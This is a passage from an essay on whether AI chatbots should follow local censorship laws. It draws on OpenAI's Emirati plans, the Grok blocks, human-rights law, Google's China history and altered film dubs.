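The United Arab Emirates is the best test of the policy because OpenAI planned to offer both the global ChatGPT and the adapted government version there. On the day OpenAI published the policy, Albergotti reported that the global ChatGPT would work much as it does elsewhere, except where Emirati law prohibits content. In those cases, OpenAI plans to tell users that their request has triggered a restriction.

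The plan for the global version is close to the middle position, though Albergotti's example shows how easily narrow compliance can end up blocking more than the law requires. He writes that if a country banned the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, users who asked about gay rights might get a message that the request violates the law there. But a ban on promotion is not necessarily a ban on information. A user who asks whether gay sex is a crime in the country wants information about the law, and may need it to stay out of prison. The message would also tell users that asking was illegal, which could frighten them away from lawful questions. A narrower and less threatening message would be "I can't provide material that promotes this, because of the following law."

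The government version, which the Emirates reportedly hopes will follow the monarchy's political line, is a harder test. Albergotti cites no law that requires this. If the consumer rules applied, the objectivity clause would forbid it and the exception for legal compliance wouldn't permit it, but those rules don't bind a version built for a government. In its March account, OpenAI also pledged never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity, but that pledge covers only its own products, such as ChatGPT, and Albergotti describes an adaptation made through post-training.

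The remaining rules cover all deployments, and the most relevant is the ban on scaled manipulation. Whether it applies probably depends on who uses the chatbot. A civil servant who drafts a press release with it expects the government's line. But a citizen who asks a public portal why the state arrested an activist could be misled if the answer presents the monarchy's explanation as a neutral summary. OpenAI does not explain in the localization policy where persuasion becomes manipulation.

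On November 2, 2026, OpenAI and the emirate of Abu Dhabi announced four agreements. The fullest account is a state news agency text carried by Gulf News in *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). It mentions neither a tuned ChatGPT nor content restrictions, so the agreements don't settle what became of the political line. *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) quotes a senior official who dates the partnership to early 2026, around the time of Albergotti's report.

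The Abu Dhabi government has launched an administrative project rather than a chatbot with political opinions. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, the emirate is converting some of its regulations into a form that AI systems can read, so that the systems can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. Officials make the final decisions. The first pilot covers food imports, and Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026) stresses that it is the only part that exists so far of what the emirate calls the first AI-native government.

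Each assessment in the pilot can be traced to the regulation behind it. If a system can show a food importer which rule a shipment breaks, it is reasonable to expect a chatbot's notice to name the law that required an omission. The technical problems differ, because a permit check begins with a defined set of rules and a chatbot may be asked anything. Still, a developer that claims to omit only what the law requires should know which law it is applying.

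OpenAI also signed a five-year agreement with Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, to promote AI in government, business and education across the Emirates. Gulf News reports no rules about the models' output. OpenAI recommends its notice rule to customers such as schools and ministries but does not require it, so this agreement could eventually affect what Emiratis read more than the government chatbot does.

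### Grok and two kinds of law

Local law can also protect people from a chatbot. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because users were using it to make sexualized pictures of real people without their consent. X announced its geo-block days later, and both countries eventually restored access.

Supporters of narrow compliance can count this as a success, because two governments enforced a rule that protected their residents and the company changed its product. Users in Jakarta do not seem to have lost anything they had a right to.

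But a geo-block depends on where the user is, and the person who needs protection may be somewhere else. Suppose a man in a country with no such law asks Grok for a picture of a woman in Jakarta in her underwear. A geo-block in Indonesia doesn't stop him, and he can post the picture where her friends and family will see it. For this kind of harm, applying the restriction only where the law applies gives up most of the benefit, and a worldwide rule would work better.

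Six months earlier, in July 2025, a Turkish court had blocked some of the same chatbot's content for a very different reason, after Grok produced insults to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison.

The two cases look much alike by the tests of the middle position, since each involves a binding rule, a defined territory and a company that can tell users what it has withheld. But the rules on sexualized images protect private people from having their likeness abused, while the Turkish law protects the most powerful person in the country from ridicule. A company that wants to obey the first and resist the second needs a reason beyond narrow compliance.

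The Turkish case also shows why narrow compliance is harder for a chatbot than for a social network. A court can order a social network to remove particular posts, and the network can remove only those. A chatbot can write a new insult in different words, so to comply reliably, its developer has to predict what the court would object to and train or filter the model accordingly. The safest prediction covers far more than the original insults. A model that avoids Erdoğan altogether would satisfy the court, but it would also deny Turkish users ordinary criticism of his economic policy, which the order didn't concern. Developers have little commercial reason to do the extra work that narrow compliance requires.

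### Bad laws, informal requests and government customers

The main objection to the middle position is that obeying an abusive law makes the company part of the abuse. If FIDH is right that enforcing Article 112 violates free expression, then helping to enforce it through a chatbot is wrong, even with a polite notice. Supporters can reply that the user at least learns from the notice that something is missing and can look for it elsewhere, whereas she would learn nothing from a blocked chatbot. This reply works when the missing material is small and available from other sources. It fails when a law requires the company to hand over a dissident's conversations or to state a falsehood, because telling the user doesn't undo the handover, and an answer that states a falsehood while admitting it is false would be absurd.

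OpenAI's own rules partly support the objection. Their ban on enabling persecution applies to every deployment, which implies that the company would refuse some legal demands. But somebody has to decide when enforcement becomes persecution, and the text of a local law can't settle that. International human-rights standards are the obvious basis for that decision, and a company that adopts them may have to leave some markets.

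A second worry is that much of the pressure on companies never takes the form of law. In the Emirates, the customer, the investor and the state overlap. Albergotti reports that G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and the national security adviser. MGX, an investment vehicle that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. Someone in his position can make his preferences known without a statute. Narrow compliance does let employees answer him with "show us the law". A government that has to put its demand in writing exposes it to courts, journalists and other governments. A democracy may well then drop an embarrassing demand, but an absolute monarchy can simply issue the law, so there the rule does more to publicize demands than to restrain them.

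The notice rule is weakest where the government is the customer. OpenAI argues in the *Model Spec* that users can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience. This may be enough for an Emirati official with a phone, provided the global ChatGPT remains available and he suspects that the ministry's version is different. It is much less help to a child who uses only her school's chatbot, or to someone on a government website who doesn't know that an OpenAI model is writing the answers.

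OpenAI could close most of this gap by basing the duty to notify on who reads the answer. A ministry's internal drafting tool could follow the ministry's line without a notice in each response, since the staff know whose tool it is. If the same model answered pupils or the public, the consumer rule would require each answer to show what the government had removed or added. Some governments would refuse to buy on those terms, and OpenAI would then have to decide whether to drop the notice or lose the sale.

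## The case for one standard everywhere, and for leaving markets that forbid it

A company that obeys local law narrowly has trouble explaining why it would enforce Indonesia's rule on sexualized images but resist Turkey's law against insulting the president, since both are binding. Supporters of a single standard base the distinction on international human-rights law. They think a developer should withhold the same things everywhere, for reasons it could defend under that law, and otherwise vary answers only with the facts of the place the user asks about. If a government forbids this, they think the developer should refuse the order, fight it in court or leave the market.

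A developer who applies one standard everywhere can still have its model refuse to explain some things, such as how to make nerve gas, as long as it refuses in every country. But the developer can't let the model tell a user in Boston how many people Thailand has prosecuted for insulting the king and withhold the number from a user in Bangkok.

### The three-part test in Article 19

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty from 1966, gives everyone a right to seek and receive information as well as to express opinions. A chatbot's user therefore has a right to ask questions and read the answers, whether or not the model has any right to speak.

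A state may restrict this right only if the restriction passes all three tests. *General comment No. 34* (2011), from the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the treaty, explains what each requires. One is that the restriction must rest on a law that is public, precise enough for people to know what it forbids, and doesn't give officials unlimited discretion. An informal call from a ministry fails this test. China's demand that AI uphold "core socialist values" would probably fail too, because nobody could tell from that phrase which sentences are illegal.

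The restriction must also serve an aim on a closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. Protecting a government from embarrassment isn't on the list. The Committee requires limits based on morals to draw on more than one tradition, so a country's customs don't automatically qualify.

Finally, the restriction must be necessary and proportionate. The government has to show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat, and choose the least intrusive measure that would work. The Committee also rejects the "margin of appreciation", the leeway some courts give national authorities to judge what local conditions require. A developer who adapts a model to each society grants very similar leeway.

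The case of Rafael Marques de Morais, an Angolan journalist, is an example of a restriction on speech failing. In 1999 he wrote that President dos Santos was responsible "for the destruction of the country" and for promoting corruption. Twenty police officers arrested him at gunpoint, and the state held him for 40 days. A court sentenced him to six months in prison, which the Supreme Court upheld but suspended. Angolan law barred him from using truth as a defense because he had accused the president.

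In *Rafael Marques de Morais v. Angola* (2005), the Committee was willing to assume that Angola had a legal basis and a legitimate aim, such as protecting the president's reputation. It still rejected the restriction because the punishment was disproportionate. A president is a public figure and has to put up with criticism, and the ban on proving the truth made the punishment even harder to justify.

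France passed the test in a harder case. The Gayssot Act, a French law of 1990, makes it a crime to contest the crimes against humanity for which the Nuremberg tribunal tried Nazi leaders. That year Robert Faurisson, a literature professor, told a magazine that the gas chambers were a "myth" and "a dishonest fabrication". French courts convicted him and the magazine's editor, and on appeal ordered them to pay a total of about 374,000 francs.

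The Committee upheld the conviction in *Robert Faurisson v. France* (1996). It found that the restriction had a basis in law and protected the rights of others by letting the Jewish community live free from fear of an atmosphere of antisemitism. It accepted that the restriction was necessary because a French minister had stated that Holocaust denial was the principal vehicle for antisemitism, and it found nothing in the file to undermine this.

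The UN Human Rights Committee did not approve the law in general, however. It accepted that applying the Act to other facts might violate the Covenant, and one member, Nisuke Ando, worried that courts could stretch the word "contest" to cover ordinary opinions. Fifteen years later the Committee went further and declared that laws penalizing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the Covenant. A developer who adopts human-rights law as a standard will therefore sometimes find that the law is unsettled.

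Faurisson's conviction also depended on conditions in France at the time, as three members stressed in a separate opinion. The same test could therefore allow a restriction in one country and reject it in another, so the slogan "one standard everywhere" is slightly misleading. In practice, the French law should change little in a chatbot's answers. In France and everywhere else, the chatbot can explain what deniers claim and why historians reject it, and can decline to write denial propaganda.

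Thailand's law on insulting the king looks more like Angola's. Thailand accepted the test when it ratified the Covenant. The Committee is concerned about lèse-majesté laws (laws against insulting a monarch), opposes harsher penalties based solely on who the target is, and considers prison never appropriate for defamation. Article 112's ban on threatening the king would probably pass the test, but its ban on insulting him, which carries the same prison terms, probably wouldn't.

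Under a single standard, the model would quote the words that led to convictions if the Bangkok user asked, rather than leave them out as it did under narrow compliance. A good reason to quote them is that she can't judge the law, or safely avoid breaking it, without knowing what people went to prison for saying.

The test also distinguishes between the two disputes over Grok. Banning sexualized pictures of real people protects their privacy, which is one of the rights of others, but Turkey's law has the same defect as Angola's.

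Applying the test is harder for a developer than for the Committee, which had Marques de Morais's evidence and took about two and a half years to decide his complaint. A developer has to decide in advance for whole classes of questions, in countries it may know poorly, and without hearing from anyone affected. It will get some of these decisions wrong. But narrow compliance and cultural fit also require difficult judgments about foreign countries.

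### What human-rights standards ask of a company

The Covenant binds states, not companies, and some of the states most relevant here aren't parties to it. China signed it in 1998 but hasn't ratified it. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, partly address this by giving companies their own responsibility to respect human rights.

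Under Principle 23 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should comply with all applicable laws and respect internationally recognized human rights wherever they operate. When the two conflict, a company should "seek ways to honour the principles" of those rights. If local conditions make full respect impossible, it should respect them as far as it can and be able to show what it did. It should also treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance, so that its lawyers take the risk of helping a secret police force as seriously as the risk of breaking a licensing rule.

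Some organizations already apply these standards to AI. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, extends Principle 23 to model developers in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) compared AI rules in six jurisdictions against human-rights law. The United States scored highest, at 93.8 percent, and China lowest, at 12 percent. The European Union scored 91.3 percent despite the researchers' concern about its broad rules on hate speech, so high scores don't simply reflect an absence of regulation.

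Principle 23 doesn't settle whether a company should leave, though. Its phrase "seek ways" is loose enough to cover a company that stays, omits as little as it can and tells its users about the omissions. The British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) lists several responses to a conflicting law, including a legal challenge, delayed compliance, "responsible non-compliance" and, finally, exit.

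Principle 19 comes closer, because it covers harm that a company is linked to through a business partner, and a government customer could be one. Under the principle, a company with leverage over the partner should use it. If it has no leverage and can't gain any, it should consider ending the relationship, but only after considering the harm that leaving would do. The worse the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change. The decision then depends on how much leverage the company has and what its users would lose if it left. Google's experience in China is the most detailed record of a company trying to weigh the two.

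### Google.cn, 2006 to 2010

Starting in 2000, Google offered search in Chinese from servers outside China. Google did not censor the service, but Chinese internet providers filtered it. In the fall of 2002, Google became completely unavailable in China. The company held out rather than enter the market on Chinese terms, and access largely returned within about two weeks, according to *Testimony of Google Inc* (Schrage, 2006), a statement to a congressional hearing by the company's head of public affairs.

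The slow, unreliable service that followed did more damage than the blackout. Google.com was unreachable from China about 10 percent of the time, Google's image search about half the time, and Google News nearly always. By one outside measurement, Google's pages took more than seven times as long to load as those of Baidu, the leading Chinese search engine. Baidu's share of the search market rose from 2.5 percent in 2003 to 46 percent in 2005, while Google's fell below 30 percent. Better products and heavy marketing helped Baidu, but Google blamed its decline mainly on its own slowness.

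Google decided that only servers inside China would solve this, and running them required a license that obliged it to filter. On January 25, 2006, it launched google.cn, a self-censored service. The OpenNet Initiative, a research project on internet censorship, notes that Yahoo and Microsoft had recently made similar decisions.

The Independent reported that within minutes of the launch, filtered search results for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, left out scores of sites and sent users to articles on Chinese government websites condemning the group. Searches on the Dalai Lama, Taiwanese independence, "democracy" and "human rights" were similar and mostly returned only official sites or those with Chinese addresses.

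Google described this as removing links, which is omission, but removing critical pages from ranked search results moves the government's pages to the top. A user who looked up Falun Gong got a one-sided account, much as if somebody had written a replacement. An AI model could produce the same result if a developer removed foreign sources from its search results and had it summarize the rest.

Google added three safeguards. It displayed a notice on every page from which it had removed results. It kept Gmail and its blogging service on servers outside China, so that its Chinese servers would hold no private messages that the police could demand. It also kept the unfiltered Chinese-language version of google.com available to anyone who could reach it.

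The notice said that local law and regulation kept some results from appearing, according to the Internet Governance Project, though some sensitive keywords returned no results at all. It didn't name the law or the subject of the missing pages, so it disclosed less than OpenAI now promises for ChatGPT. Still, Schrage told Congress that no other company in China had disclosed that much. Four years later, Index on Censorship, a free-expression group, credited the notices with changing how other search engines in China operated.

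Google defended filtering its search results in China by arguing that partial access was better than none. In the post *Google in China*, its senior policy counsel, McLaughlin (2006), conceded that filtering compromised Google's mission but argued that failing to serve a fifth of the world's population compromised it "far more severely". Schrage said Google estimated that filtering would affect fewer than 2 percent of searches in China, because most people were looking for local news, games, travel and the like.

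The 2 percent estimate is plausible and deserves some weight. But it counts a question about a massacre the same as one about the weather, and the case against google.cn never depended on most searches being worse.

In his testimony, Schrage also cited a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences survey of internet users in five Chinese cities. Large majorities wanted controls on pornography and violence, but only 7.6 percent thought the authorities should control political content. Respondents may not have answered frankly, and city dwellers who were online in 2005 were hardly typical of China. Even so, the survey makes it hard to defend google.cn's political filtering as adaptation to what Chinese users wanted.

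Critics objected on principle and on strategy. Reporters Without Borders accused Google of "hypocrisy" in *Google launches censored version of its search-engine* (2006). The Committee to Protect Journalists had documented internet censorship in 22 countries over the previous year (CPJ 2006). In testimony for the same hearings, it argued that Western companies had the better technology and should use it as leverage to resist censorship. With hindsight, CPJ probably overestimated that leverage, because Google had already lost half the market to Baidu and had little to threaten China with.

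Schrage himself gave the strongest argument for staying out of China, which was that Google should not be "actively complicit" in limiting access to information. In 2006 Google's own engineers began censoring its results, which the Chinese state had done until then.

Four years later Google changed its mind, and the filtering was only part of the reason. On January 12, 2010, it disclosed a cyberattack from China on itself and more than twenty other American companies. It had also found signs that third parties were routinely reading the Gmail accounts of dozens of human-rights activists connected with China. The Economic Observer's *Google to Stop Censoring Search Results in China* (2010) reprints the announcement, in which Google said it would stop censoring google.cn and accepted that this might mean closing the site and its Chinese offices.

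On March 22 the company followed through by redirecting google.cn to its Hong Kong site, which offered uncensored results in the simplified characters that mainland readers use. In *A new approach to China* (2010), it again cited the attacks and the surveillance, along with Chinese attempts over the previous year to limit speech online. Google no longer censored the results itself, though mainland filtering could still interrupt searches.

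Chinese officials then threatened not to renew Google's license. In June, a day before the license was due to expire, the company replaced the automatic redirect with a page linking to the Hong Kong site, as Index on Censorship's *Google adopt "new approach" in Chinese censorship battle* (2010) reported. China renewed the license in July. This small change let the government say that google.cn was obeying the law and let Google say that it wasn't censoring. But in 2014, China began blocking nearly all of Google's services.

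Google's exit was less purely a matter of principle than supporters of exit sometimes suggest. Google censored for four years, left when someone attacked its systems and users, and kept some other business in China. But it did stop censoring, at a real cost, and Schrage had told Congress in 2006 that Google would reconsider if the approach didn't work.

### Dragonfly

In August 2018 the journalist Ryan Gallagher revealed in *The Intercept* that Google was preparing to return to China with a censored search app, code-named Dragonfly. A small part of its staff had been building the app since the spring of 2017. It would remove websites that China blocked and show no results for some searches about human rights, democracy, religion or protest. Leaked documents described a notice telling users that some results might be missing because of legal requirements, a safeguard kept from 2006.

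Private data apparently was not protected. Gallagher later reported that a prototype linked searches to users' phone numbers. In China a phone number identifies its owner, so the authorities could have found out who had searched for a banned subject. That exposure is worse than leaving out a result, and a notice about missing results does not fix it.

Most of Google's employees learned about Dragonfly from the press. About 1,400 of them signed a letter that August demanding more openness and a say in the ethics of their work. Some resigned, including the research scientist Jack Poulson. In November a group of employees publicly signed an open letter calling on Google to cancel the project, and hundreds of colleagues added their names.

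Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had defended the idea in October with an updated version of Schrage's estimate, saying that tests showed Google could answer well over 99 percent of searches. In December he told Congress that the company had no plans to launch in China, and in July 2019 Karan Bhatia, a Google executive, told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

The protest shows that staff can enforce a company's standard when outsiders can't, because staff know what the company is building. But this check is fragile, since it depended on somebody leaking the documents first. Members of Congress were also pressing Google, so it isn't clear how much the employees achieved on their own.

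### Does leaving abandon users?

In 2006, McLaughlin made the most serious objection to leaving, which is that the company avoids complicity but its users lose a useful service and whatever honest information the service still carried. How much they lose depends on what they would have done with full access, and on whether a block stops them from getting that access.

In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested the effect of full access on about 1,800 university students in Beijing over 18 months. Some students got free software for getting around China's internet controls, while a control group got no software. Another group got the software and temporary encouragement to read foreign news, such as small prizes for quizzes whose answers appeared in the Chinese edition of *The New York Times*.

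Free access alone had very little effect. Nearly half of the students never used the software, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news sites. Encouragement had a much larger effect. Students who received it kept reading foreign news after the rewards stopped, learned about events that censors had kept from them, and came to trust their government less. They passed on a little of what they had learned to their roommates.

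Both sides can use this experiment. If few students look for sensitive material even when they can get it free, then Chinese users probably lost little political information when Google left. But they had probably lost little from google.cn's missing results as well, and they might rarely have used an uncensored Google for politics. The encouraged students are better evidence for keeping full access. Their lack of interest came partly from not knowing what they were missing, and a little encouragement, which a censored service can't give, had lasting effects.

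Chen and Yang's subjects were students at good universities in the capital, and the encouragement they received was more deliberate than anything a search engine does. The study measured what people do with open access and did not test what happens when a company leaves.

In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts studied China's blocking of Instagram on September 29, 2014, during the pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong. Millions of mainland users had been using Instagram mostly for food, friends and travel. Hobbs and Roberts compared millions of individual actions on social media before and after the block, and also used data on app downloads and Wikipedia visits.

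They found that the government's block, meant to hide pictures of the Hong Kong protests, led millions of people to get VPNs, the same kind of tool that Chen and Yang gave away. The VPNs also gave them access to everything else that China had blocked. New users who had shown little interest in politics joined Twitter and Facebook and began reading blocked Wikipedia pages, following Chinese activists and discussing the protests.

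The block is the most likely cause of the surge in VPNs, given the timing and because Instagram's users had suddenly lost something they wanted. The protests themselves might also have made people curious, and there was no control group to rule this out. Many other users didn't try to get around the block and lost access, so the benefits went to people with the skill and motivation to do so.

The Instagram study and Google's history together suggest that how users lose a service affects what they do next. Google's service got slowly worse before 2006 and users drifted to Baidu, whereas Instagram's users lost access overnight and looked for ways to get it back. A company may therefore do its users more good by refusing an order and making the government block it openly than by letting its service decline or quietly closing its local site.

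Wikipedia kept to its single standard in Turkey and was blocked there for more than two years. In April 2017 the Turkish authorities demanded changes to articles that described links between the Turkish state and militant groups in Syria. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the encyclopedia but leaves its content to volunteer editors, refused to remove the material. Turkey blocked every language edition on April 29. The Foundation challenged the block in the Turkish courts and later took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. In December 2019 Turkey's Constitutional Court ruled ten to six that the block violated freedom of expression, and access returned on January 15, 2020.

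Wikipedia's refusal to edit its pages for Turkey is the best case for supporters of one standard. Turkish readers got the same encyclopedia as everyone else, and Wikipedia won a ruling that others could cite, which it could not have done if it had quietly edited the pages. But readers went without Wikipedia for more than two and a half years, and some students left school before it returned. The outcome also depended on a court willing to rule against the government. China has blocked every edition of Wikipedia since 2019, and no Chinese court has lifted the block.

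Wikipedia also had less to lose than most companies, because it sells no advertising and had no Turkish revenue to protect. Nearly three years of waiting would be much more expensive for an AI developer with investors, local staff and a government contract.

### When the product is a chatbot

Search engines and encyclopedias are imperfect guides to AI, and the differences don't all favor the same side.

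The effects of censorship would be harder to contain in a chatbot than they were on google.cn. Google could remove particular pages and leave the other 98 percent of searches alone. A model that learns in post-training to avoid one subject may also become evasive about related subjects, and users see a single finished answer instead of a list with gaps. The old argument that a censored service is nearly as good as a full one is therefore weaker for AI, at least until a developer measures how far the restrictions spread.

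On the other hand, a chatbot might partly solve the problem of low demand. Few of Chen and Yang's students went looking for foreign news, but someone who asks a chatbot for a walking tour of central Beijing could learn what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 without seeking it out. If so, an uncensored chatbot would do more good than an uncensored search engine, and losing it would do more harm. This is speculation, since neither study tested anything like a chatbot.

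Users who lose a foreign model also have alternatives. In China these include models from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which came last among the eight that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues ranked for free expression. That ranking is a weak argument against leaving, because a foreign developer licensed to operate in China would have to follow the same rules. Its users wouldn't get a franker account of the Communist Party, though they might get better help with physics homework and perhaps a notice when an answer was restricted.

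Good local substitutes also make a repeat of the Instagram effect less likely. People bothered to get a VPN because their friends and photographs were on Instagram, and no Chinese app could replace those. Users have fewer such ties to a chatbot, although that may change as it accumulates years of their conversations.

A developer that leaves a market must also decide whether to serve people who return through a VPN. Google kept its Hong Kong site open to the mainland. In 2024 OpenAI, which had never offered ChatGPT in China, began blocking programmers there from using its models. Leaving a market and also blocking people who take the trouble to return gives up most of the benefit Hobbs and Roberts found. A developer may have good security reasons to block them, but it can't justify the block as a defense of users' access to information.

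The developer of an open-weight model could close its service in a country and leave the model behind, an option Google didn't have. The trained parameters are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and no government can switch off every copy. But most people use AI through an app on a phone, and they would still depend on whoever runs a service locally.

Anyone who runs a copy of a model can also retrain it to remove censorship or add it. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided. A ministry could also train an uncensored model to avoid such questions, without telling users. The original developer would have no contract to enforce and no way to withdraw the altered version.

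The case for refusing is strongest where a government wants a special version and the ordinary one remains available. If OpenAI declined to build a chatbot that follows the Emirati monarchy's political line, people in the Emirates could still use the global ChatGPT, so the objection that refusing abandons users would hardly apply. The government might adapt an open-weight model instead, and OpenAI couldn't stop it, but the government would have to do the work itself and persuade people to use a chatbot without ChatGPT's name.

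## Films, television and games altered for a market without the audience knowing

ChatGPT's name is valuable to a government because people assume they know what product they are getting. Film distributors relied on a similar assumption decades earlier. In August 1952, West Germans who bought a ticket to *Casablanca*, starring Humphrey Bogart and Ingrid Bergman, saw a version with no Nazis in it.

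### *Casablanca* in West Germany

In the 1942 film *Casablanca*, the Czechoslovak resistance fighter Victor Laszlo has escaped from a concentration camp and must leave the city before the German Major Strasser stops him. For the West German release, Warner Bros. cut every scene with Nazis and almost every mention of the war, according to KUNC's *What's 'Casablanca' Without Nazis?* (2017). The cuts included the scene in which customers at Rick's Café drown out German soldiers by singing the *Marseillaise*. Laszlo became Victor Larsen, a Norwegian atomic physicist who has discovered "delta rays" and is on the run from Interpol. Where Bogart's character talks about the concentration camp, the German voice actor says only that Larsen broke out of jail.

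About a fifth of the film went missing. The German film database entry for *Casablanca* gives this version 82 minutes and the original 102.

According to KUNC, Warner wanted to please German audiences and needed approval from the FSK, the film industry's own ratings board. Many West Germans did not want to be confronted with the war, and officials worried that seeing Nazis on screen might revive a longing for them. The studios also needed the money. *Censorship, Scripts, Suppression, and Selection*, a study of another Hollywood film recut for West Germany, reports that foreign sales brought in about 40 percent of Hollywood's revenue at the time. Distributors had also seen the American occupation authorities withdraw *Action in the North Atlantic*. A scene in which a German submarine commander deliberately runs down a lifeboat had caused disturbances in cinemas in Bavaria and Bremen.

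Nobody seems to have told the audience that Warner had changed *Casablanca*. The one clue, Davidowicz points out in *Sprache und Musik in der Filmedition*, was that the opening credits still listed Conrad Veidt, who played Major Strasser, although Strasser never appears in the changed version.

The film did well at the box office, but critics were lukewarm. They took it for an ordinary Warner B picture, and the changes had roughly made it one. West German television showed the original with subtitles in October 1968. The FSK approved the 82-minute version again in February 1974, so that version was probably still in circulation. ARD showed an accurate dub in October 1975.

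Ticket sales don't prove that West Germans got the film they wanted, because people who don't know that another version exists haven't chosen between the two. Someone who favors fitting a product to each society could still argue that they did, and may be right.

### *Notorious* and a dub that claimed to be faithful

In Alfred Hitchcock's *Notorious* (1946), an American agent recruits the daughter of a convicted Nazi to spy on a group of Germans in Rio de Janeiro who keep uranium in wine bottles. The Germans work for IG Farben, a real chemical conglomerate that had used concentration-camp prisoners as slave labor and whose subsidiary had supplied the gas for the death camps. Ben Hecht, the Jewish American screenwriter, deliberately put the company's name in the script.

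Hitchcock's *Notorious* opened in West Germany on September 21, 1951 as *Weißes Gift* ("White Poison"), in a dub that turned the Nazis into drug traffickers. Köppl's *Hitchcock et IG Farben* (2016) compares the dub's dialogue with the original and with a second dub that the public broadcaster ZDF commissioned in 1969.

| Original, 1946 | *Weißes Gift*, 1951 | *Berüchtigt*, 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| The villains are Nazis | The villains are drug traffickers | The villains are Nazis |
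| "Ever hear of the IG Farben Industries?" | The drug ring's headquarters seem to be in Rio | Ever heard of the German paint industry? |
| Farben planted men in South America before the war | All the trails lead to South America | People from there went to South America before the war |

The 1951 dub changed the characters as well as the plot. When Alicia asks why she should help, Grant answers "Patriotism!" in the original and "Menschenliebe!" (love of humanity) in the German version. Her reply, a bitter attack on flag-waving patriots who pick your pocket, became a complaint that she doesn't care about other people. The German scientist Wilhelm Otto Rensler became Vladimir Koschinski, a drug maker whose Slavic name fit the politics of the early Cold War.

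It isn't clear who wanted the change. Köppl blames the FSK, but one of Hitchcock's biographers says the German distributor proudly told the director that it had rescued his film by turning the uranium into diamonds. Köppl doubts this story because he knows of no German version with diamonds.

The deception worked on people who should have been hard to fool. *Der Spiegel* praised the sharp dialogue, and a newspaper explained that the film was meant to educate the American public about opium. The head of Frankfurt's drug squad said that detectives took it very seriously as a source of information. They were not exactly careless, since the film had Hitchcock's name on it and they had no reason to suspect that the drugs were a German invention.

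In August 1969, ZDF showed its new dub for Hitchcock's 70th birthday. The announcer told viewers that the earlier version had distorted the film to spare German feelings and that this one was faithful to the original. The new dub was much closer and restored the Nazis, but it omitted all three references to IG Farben. Lip movements can't explain the omission, because the speakers are off screen for much of that dialogue. In later broadcasts, even the line about the paint industry was missing. Köppl suspects someone removed it deliberately, although he infers this from the cut itself.

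He reasonably considers the second dub more dangerous than the first. By 1969, viewers had heard a broadcaster admit to the old falsification and promise that it was over, an assurance viewers in 1951 didn't have. Anyone who was suspicious would have stopped looking. The 1969 dub became the standard German version, even for film historians.

Distributors altered other films too. They removed the Nazis from the 1954 German dub of *Rogues' Regiment*, an American film about the hunt for an SS man, and turned *Big Jim McLain*, a film about hunting communists, into a story about marijuana. The Berlin cinema Arsenal has shown *Rogues' Regiment* alongside its German dub.

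West Germans could rarely check whether a film had been altered, because cinemas had shown nearly everything dubbed since about 1950. The Goethe-Institut's *How Germany became a dubbing nation* says viewers stopped accepting dubbed versions uncritically because DVDs let them switch to the original soundtrack. But according to the film site Brenton Film, an official German DVD of *Notorious* was released first with the 1951 dub and later with the 1969 one, and buyers could tell the two apart only by the small print.

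### A married couple in Franco's Spain

In *Mogambo* (1953), a romance set in Africa, Grace Kelly plays a married woman who falls for a hunter, played by Clark Gable. Spanish censors found the adultery too shocking, according to Miller in *Trivia and Other Fun Stuff on MOGAMBO*, so the Spanish dub made Kelly's character and her husband brother and sister. The two still behaved like a married couple on screen, so their relationship now looked incestuous.

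Miller mentions this in one sentence, as film trivia, so it is weak evidence for what happened inside the censor's office. But it fits what scholars have found elsewhere. Díaz Cintas, a professor of translation, studied the Spanish version of *The Barefoot Contessa* (1954), in which Ava Gardner plays a flamenco dancer who becomes an international star. The film's picture of Spain clashed with the values of Franco's regime, and he describes a creative reworking meant to hide any criticism of Spanish customs and reinforce traditional morals.

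A ministerial order of April 23, 1941 had made this kind of change easier in Spain. It banned showing foreign films in their original language, following the examples of Italy and Germany, as *Spain's History with Classic Hollywood* (2020) recounts. When audiences hear only the dub, a censor can change a marriage in the story by rewriting a few lines. *Regulations and legislation on ecclesiastical and state cinema censorship in Franco's Spain* dates the beginnings of the censorship system to 1936, on Franco's side in the civil war, and its last traces to 1985, ten years after Franco died.

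The censors could hardly have added a notice explaining that they had made the couple brother and sister because the wife commits adultery, since the dub was supposed to hide the adultery. Warner's German branch had a similar problem with *Casablanca*, because any honest explanation of the cuts would have mentioned the Nazis. A vaguer notice could state only that the story differs from the original, but a regime that wants audiences to mistake its morals for Hollywood's would not want even that.

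The Spanish dub of *Mogambo* changed the sound but left the pictures intact, so attentive viewers could see evidence of the alteration on screen. Warner changed the sound of *Casablanca* and also cut footage, so viewers could not detect the changes in the same way.

### *Fight Club* on Tencent Video

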